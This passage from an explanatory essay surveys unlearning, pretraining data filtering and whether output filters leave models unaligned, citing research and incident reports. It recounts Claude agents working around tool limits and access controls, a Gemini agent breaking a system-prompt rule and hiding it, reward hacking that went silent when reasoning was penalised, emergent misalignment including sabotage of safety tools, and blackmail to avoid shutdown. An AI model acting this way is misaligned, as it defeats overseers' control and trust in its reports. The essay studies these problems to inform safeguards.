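recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

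A rate near 100% means that unlearning removed almost nothing. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Much knowledge came back even when unlearning was strong enough to damage the model's other abilities, so the need to protect those abilities was not the main obstacle to removing the knowledge.

Unlearning worked better on facts the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, trained the model on them, and then had it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which confirms that learning some birthdays doesn't reveal the others. Information from late training may therefore be easier to remove, although this rests on a single dataset. Experiments that teach a model new facts just to erase them probably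 make unlearning look better than it is.

The test could fail to detect a method that hides each fact separately, because recovering some facts would not expose the rest. It also doesn't work for skills, because practising one programming task helps with another.

### Unlearning that lasts longer

Later studies confirm that the older methods are weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known ones on hazardous biology, and none prevented a model from relearning the subject once the researchers had tried enough training settings. Relearning is a looser test than Deeb and Roger's, because training on the subject can teach new facts as well as uncover old ones. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with access to the internals of a model that had undergone unlearning raised its biology score to 64.7%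 without retraining it, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

A newer method, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), focuses on minor components of a model's internal representations, which earlier methods had neglected. In a test on hacking knowledge, the score after unlearning was 25.9% and rose to only 31.6% after relearning. Two comparison versions would have looked better before relearning, with scores below 20%, but they rose to about 37%.

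*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds a step after unlearning, in which the developer trains a new model from random weights to imitate the old model's outputs. The new model resisted relearning much better. This makes sense because it learns from the old model's outputs and has little opportunity to acquire what those outputs don't reveal. The drawback is the expense of training another model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

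### Leaving dangerous biology out of pretraining

A developer that has to train a new model anyway can first remove the material from the training data. This is called data filtering, and it is different from the filters that check a finished model's inputs and outputs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public experiment on data filtering.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on versions filtered to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. As a safe substitute for that knowledge, they used a public set of related but fairly harmless questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

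Their filter worked in two stages. The first flagged any text that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. In the second, a small language model classified the flagged texts to determine which to remove. Both stages together needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged text, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part that contained more scientific text.

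Always choosing the longest answer in the original multiple-choice test gave a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that test. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

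The researchers then retrained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 training steps. The models still resisted, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

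O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a high barrier in absolute terms. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to do that could continue for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the training set they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Data filtering failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. The models trained on filtered data answered well because they could read and reason about facts they hadn't learned in training, as a chatbot with web search would. Circuit breaking prevented such answers, so the two methods complement each other. But nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt.

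This weakness could be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. Access control would then determine who gets the knowledge, and the weights would contain little of it.

The researchers also added false texts about biology to the training data, to replace the missing knowledge with errors. This gave no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false texts still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

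### How much do other experiments find?

Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter eliminated a third of the model's advantage over chance:

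(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But it had known little about the subject to begin with, so there was little room for a large effect. The team also found that a classifier can do poorly on real data even if it does well on test documents. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six at recognising artificial examples of harmful text, but adding it to the chosen filter made the trained model slightly better at answering the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues left resistance to further training for later work.

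Anthropic did not say in that post whether it trains its public Claude models on data filtered this way. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their data.

A model trained without documents about a subject can still learn about it from passing remarks in other documents. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short quotations in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual words and phrases from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

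Filtering medical text out of the training data had a larger effect on larger models. The largest model trained without medical passages predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

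Rathi and Radford found that removing individual medical passages from the training data made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing many others. Models whose training data had whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training, but how well this works depends on how they filter.

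*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the research to protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others. Later training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, though larger models needed more computation.

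### How long does the effect last?

The most recent results make data filtering look less durable than *Deep Ignorance* does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with up to about 1 billion weights. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. They measured how much medical text each model needed in later training to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for their largest models.

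| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) | Compared with removing documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 | 1 × |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 × |
| Removing individual words and phrases | 0.23 | 2.2 × |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 | 20.4 × |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The advantage over simple removal grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Performance fell slightly on general text, more on biology and most on medicine.

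Simple removal failed after 0.1 million tokens here but held for about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the two studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer difficult questions about their content. *Deep Ignorance* also used a larger model and a narrower subject. Correct answers are the more relevant measure for a rule against dangerous knowledge, but a developer can't infer from either figure how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

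Even the best result in the table, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Suppression makes the subject harder to relearn, but someone with suitable text and a modest budget can still teach it to the model again.

Developers also face practical obstacles, because a classifier that labels millions of documents will make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to limit the damage by confining what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network, which the developer can then remove. When some labels were wrong, this method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than data filtering did. Filtering also conflicts with commercial interests, since a company short of text may be reluctant to discard 8% of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters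 that select for quality, not safety, and found signs that developers with a lot of computing power may do better with looser filters or none.

### Facts, skills and ways of behaving

Data filtering suits rules meant to keep a broad, specialised body of facts out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest.

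Behaviour is different, because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. In two earlier studies, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found no consistent resistance to retraining. A model may need to be trained on some harmful text to recognise and reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that data filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

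Post-training is therefore the natural way to instil rules about behaviour, such as refusing certain requests or responding carefully to someone in distress, even though it is easy to undo. The developer of a closed model controls any later training and can check whether the behaviour has survived, but the people who run an open-weight model can train the rule out if they want to.

Skills are the hardest case because they draw on material that is harmless by itself, as Moonshot found with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved. Unlearning faces the same problem, and no test can yet reliably show whether a skill is gone. A developer that has to restrict a skill will probably need to limit who can use the model as well as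 change its weights.

A single fact about one person falls between these cases. None of these experiments removed such a fact, but some developers remove personal information in bulk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes deleting sensitive personal details before pretraining. Deleting the false pages about Lindqvist from the training data would help only with the next model. In the current one, unlearning could stop the accusation from appearing but would probably leave it in the weights. Whether that would satisfy her right to erasure depends on whether weights count as personal data, which is unsettled.

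## Does compliance by filter leave the model itself unaligned?

Compliance by filter doesn't necessarily leave the model unaligned, because a filter doesn't change the model. If the developer complies with the order about Clara Lindqvist by adding an output filter, the model is still just as likely to call her a fraudster wherever the filter doesn't run. That alone doesn't make the model *unaligned*, meaning that it tends to act against what its developer, its users or the public could reasonably want. The model may never have had such a tendency, or the rule itself may be the problem.

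Training a rule into the weights is not always safer than using a filter. Training can teach a model to hide a behaviour, and it can change behaviour the rule doesn't cover.

### From a filter to a disposition

The worry about filters rests on a short argument:

1. A wrapper changes what goes into a model or what comes out, but not the weights.
2. The weights decide what the model does wherever the wrapper is absent or fails to recognise the problem.
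3. Good behaviour behind a wrapper is therefore no evidence of how the model behaves in those places.

The first step is true by definition. The second holds even for system prompts, which work only if the weights lead the model to follow them. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent built from an official tutorial by Google and the data science site Kaggle. After an unexpected response from one of its tools, the agent noted in its reasoning that the system prompt contained a clear rule and that it could obey by refusing. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

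A little arithmetic shows how far the third step holds. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has a bad disposition, which makes it accuse Lindqvist in 30% of answers, or a good one, which means it never does. Each set of clean answers shifts the odds like this:

odds of good after = odds of good before × P(clean answers | good) ÷ P(clean answers | bad)

Without a filter, the bad model gives ten clean answers with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so ten clean answers raise the odds of the good disposition over the bad one by a factor of about 35. If a filter silently removes 98% of the accusations, the bad model appears clean 99.4% of the time. Even 100 clean answers then raise the odds by a factor of only 1.8, and with a perfect filter they would not change the odds at all.

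The developer can judge the model itself better than a tester can, because it can read what the filter removed. Outsiders can occasionally read the removed text too, as when Chinese chatbots sent answers to the browser and then deleted them.

### Unchanged does not mean unaligned

The argument is enough to conclude that a tester doesn't know the model's disposition, but not that the disposition is bad. When Moonshot's filter rejected harmless questions about Nintendo's annual report, the model itself didn't need correcting.

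In other cases the rule is at fault, as when Qwen's filter removed a correct answer about who leads China. Training the model to avoid the question would have built compliance into its weights, but made it less honest. DeepSeek-R1's stock statements about Taiwan are an example of the result. Anyone who counts honesty as part of alignment should prefer Qwen's filter to R1's training on this subject.

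### Where the difference matters

The difference between a filtered product and its underlying model matters most clearly when people download the weights, because the filter isn't included. It also matters inside AI companies, where staff run models without the usual safeguards to find out how dangerous they are.

Anthropic had several accidents of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

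A model that believes it is in a simulation has not shown that it would harm real people. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the false briefing doesn't fully explain its behaviour. However, the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

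Long agent tasks are harder to filter because harmful actions may look routine. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies from simulated workplaces in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. A filter for prohibited content would find little to block in an edited record. To detect the harm, it would need the earlier version of the record and the user's request.

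Some harms by users are also invisible in any single message. A request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from an attacker or from the network owner's security team. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company therefore examines many prompts and answers together, which is how it identified a Chinese hacking operation that used Claude. In that case, monitoring many messages together helped where checking each one separately would have failed, and the weights did not have to change. Such monitoring would not be enough for people in distress, who also need a good answer.

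### What Claude did when something stood in its way

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) also provides evidence on how its models respond to restrictions outside the weights. It describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms that it should not have. It reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners, services that give a web page a second address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

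Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to the report quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The URL shortener case is the closest parallel to a filter. Limits on the fetching tool stopped Claude from opening certain pages directly, but Claude still had the goal of getting the page and another way to do it.

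A restriction from outside the model blocks only the routes its designer thought of. A model that is still inclined to finish the task by any means may find a route the designer missed, and more capable models will find more of them. An earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 had already described this tendency, mentioning unauthorised emails and the "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal trials, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

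The October report does not show how common the behaviour is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal, and its review was still going on.

The report also doesn't compare filters with training. Anthropic had trained these models extensively in how to behave, and their tendency to work around obstacles persisted despite that training or perhaps came from it. Training a model on thousands of tasks and rewarding it only for finishing them could make it persistent. The cases therefore raise as much concern about trained weights as about added restrictions.

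In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in its form to suggest that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it from Anthropic in October. Claude failed to recognise that this form, unlike most, should not be filled in for practice, but it did not bypass any restriction.

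Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and Rijo reports that new monitoring software blocked every case in the report. That result is less reassuring about workarounds nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related filter that detects a model's attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

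The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, ABC News reports. It had already paused some reinforcement learning after the earlier incidents, and on September 1 some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Does training the rule in work better?

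Developers could try to train away the disposition that a filter leaves in place, but an accident at Google shows how this can go wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write code that passes a particular test but doesn't solve the problem. Reasoning models often write about such a shortcut before they take it, which gives developers a warning.

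In one training run, Google penalised shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses the effect. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often words associated with them appeared, fell by 61% during training, but features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

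If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% increase would bring the total to 126 at the end. The number it took silently would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any released Google model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

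Training changed the weights in this run, and the visible sign of the problem improved. But training rewards only what the grader can measure, and here the grader measured what the model said. A filter that hid the same words from users would have been better, because Google's staff could still have read them. The same danger exists when a developer trains a model on the questions later used to test it, as China's standard allows.

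The stage at which a developer trains the rule in may also matter. A Google DeepMind team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining combined with training on example answers, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and doesn't claim the finding applies to other companies' models. If it does hold more widely, a penalty added late in training works against tendencies that formed earlier.

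### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In the best-known demonstration, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class on security, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

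This effect is called emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites follow-up studies that produced it with medical and legal advice, and adds a case closer to what a rule might require. The researchers made Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, stop refusing requests on one subject. It then refused less often on some other subjects too, although further training on a small number of examples from those subjects largely restored its refusals. A developer that trains a model to be more forthcoming about politics, for instance to satisfy an American procurement officer, would do well to check its answers on other subjects.

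In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reporting the effect in an experimental model that had learned shortcuts in coding environments used to develop Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although no one had trained it to do so.

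Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. That training worked much like a filter, because it covered only the situations the developer had thought of. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable did prevent the spread, which fits Betley and colleagues' result with the security class. Taking a permitted shortcut gives the model no reason to learn that it is a model that cheats.

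Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as the erosion of earlier safety training, which would mean the bad behaviour was there beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the damage is broad but uneven. A model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If developers could predict this reliably, they would know which subjects to retest after a change.

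Most of these experiments trained models to do something bad, whereas most rules require restraint, so the experiments don't show that teaching a model not to defame Lindqvist would make it malicious. They are more relevant to rules that require a model to mislead people, since training a model to state falsehoods about Tiananmen resembles training it to write bad code without disclosing that the code is bad.

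Good behaviour can spread too. Anthropic's models once resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The company now believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It reports that newer models no longer do this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that aims to teach both good actions and the reasons for them. This is the most promising way to train a rule in, but the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests, and the workarounds in its October report came after years of work on Claude's character.

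### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The political restrictions in DeepSeek-R1 may be a case of such spreading outside the laboratory. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports tests of whether political words in a prompt affect the quality of the code that R1 writes. CrowdStrike ran them on the published weights, without DeepSeek's app or API, so DeepSeek's filters can't explain the results.

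The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The phrase had no bearing on the task. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then scored the security of the code, and its scores agreed with a human expert's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

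R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In a separate test, R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur group but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

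R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. It often worked out a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning before replying that it couldn't assist. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". It looks like the effect of an output filter, but CrowdStrike ran the model without one, so the behaviour must be in the weights.

The refusals have a plausible link to China's content rules. The insecure code is harder to explain because no rule requires it, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained for it on purpose. The company suggests emergent misalignment as one possible explanation, in which training in favour of the government's positions may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. But CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.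 Lawfare is less cautious and says the concern about emergent misalignment in Chinese models is justified.

There are several reasons for caution. The Tibet figure corresponds to 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the normal rate, and a headline figure picked from 121 versions is probably partly due to luck. Code that mentions Tibet in the training text may also be worse than other code. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), which summarises press reports on an earlier round of the research, includes the Islamic State among the groups that received more flawed code. A model could easily treat a terrorist organisation differently without Chinese political rules.

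Results from distilled models are hard to reconcile with the political explanation. CrowdStrike found that a smaller model distilled from R1 often had even stronger biases in its code, yet Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. If the censorship training caused the bad code, distillation should have reduced both. Distillation might pass on a bias against certain names without the refusals, but nobody has shown that it did here.

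A filter for political content would not catch the problem, whatever its cause, because the code the user receives contains none. A developer in Lhasa would not notice anything wrong until somebody broke in.

### When a filter is enough

A developer can still make a product safe without first correcting the model's weights. If a filter always blocks instructions for making a nerve agent before they reach the user, potential victims are equally safe whether or not the model would write them. A model that writes them isn't clearly unaligned either, since it is doing what the user asked and the bad intention is the user's.

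A developer may have good reason to leave certain refusals out of a model's training, as Anthropic does for the defenders who use Mythos 5. Trained refusals are also too unreliable to replace the filter. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude to refuse because "we know all models can be jailbroken". Together with the case for system-level safeguards, this makes filters a reasonable main defence against misuse, provided that they are reliable and nobody obtains the weights.

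The case for relying on filters is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own actions. A person who splits a request into innocent pieces has to get past the filter from outside, whereas an agent pursuing a task works inside the system, often with its own tools and permissions, and may try thousands of ways to complete it. Containment is still worthwhile then, but when it works, the developer learns mostly about the containment and very little about the model.

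Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses safeguards against misuse separately from the model's alignment. The same separation can apply to legal rules. In the table, "unfiltered" means the tester runs the model without its wrapper.

| Type of rule | Main risk | Is a wrapper enough to control the risk? | Layer at which compliance would count as evidence of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with weapons or hacking, closed model | Users misuse the model | Often, if the filter is reliable | Weights: unfiltered refusals, including of reworded requests |
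| The same rule, open-weight model | Users misuse a copy | No | Weights: refusals or missing knowledge that survive further training |
| No false accusation against a named person | Harm to that person's reputation | Usually, for a closed model | Weights: fewer invented accusations against anyone, not just that person |
| No criticism of the government | Users lose accurate information | Yes, which is why censors use filters | None: obedience to this rule is not evidence of alignment at any layer |
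| Careful answers to people in distress | Harm that builds up over many messages | Rarely | Weights: good answers in long, unfiltered conversations |
| Agents must respect limits on access | The model works around the limits | Partly, by containing the damage | Weights: the agent stops at a limit that it could get past |
| No shortcuts or deception in the model's work | Hidden misconduct | No | Weights: honest actions, checked without training on the written reasoning |
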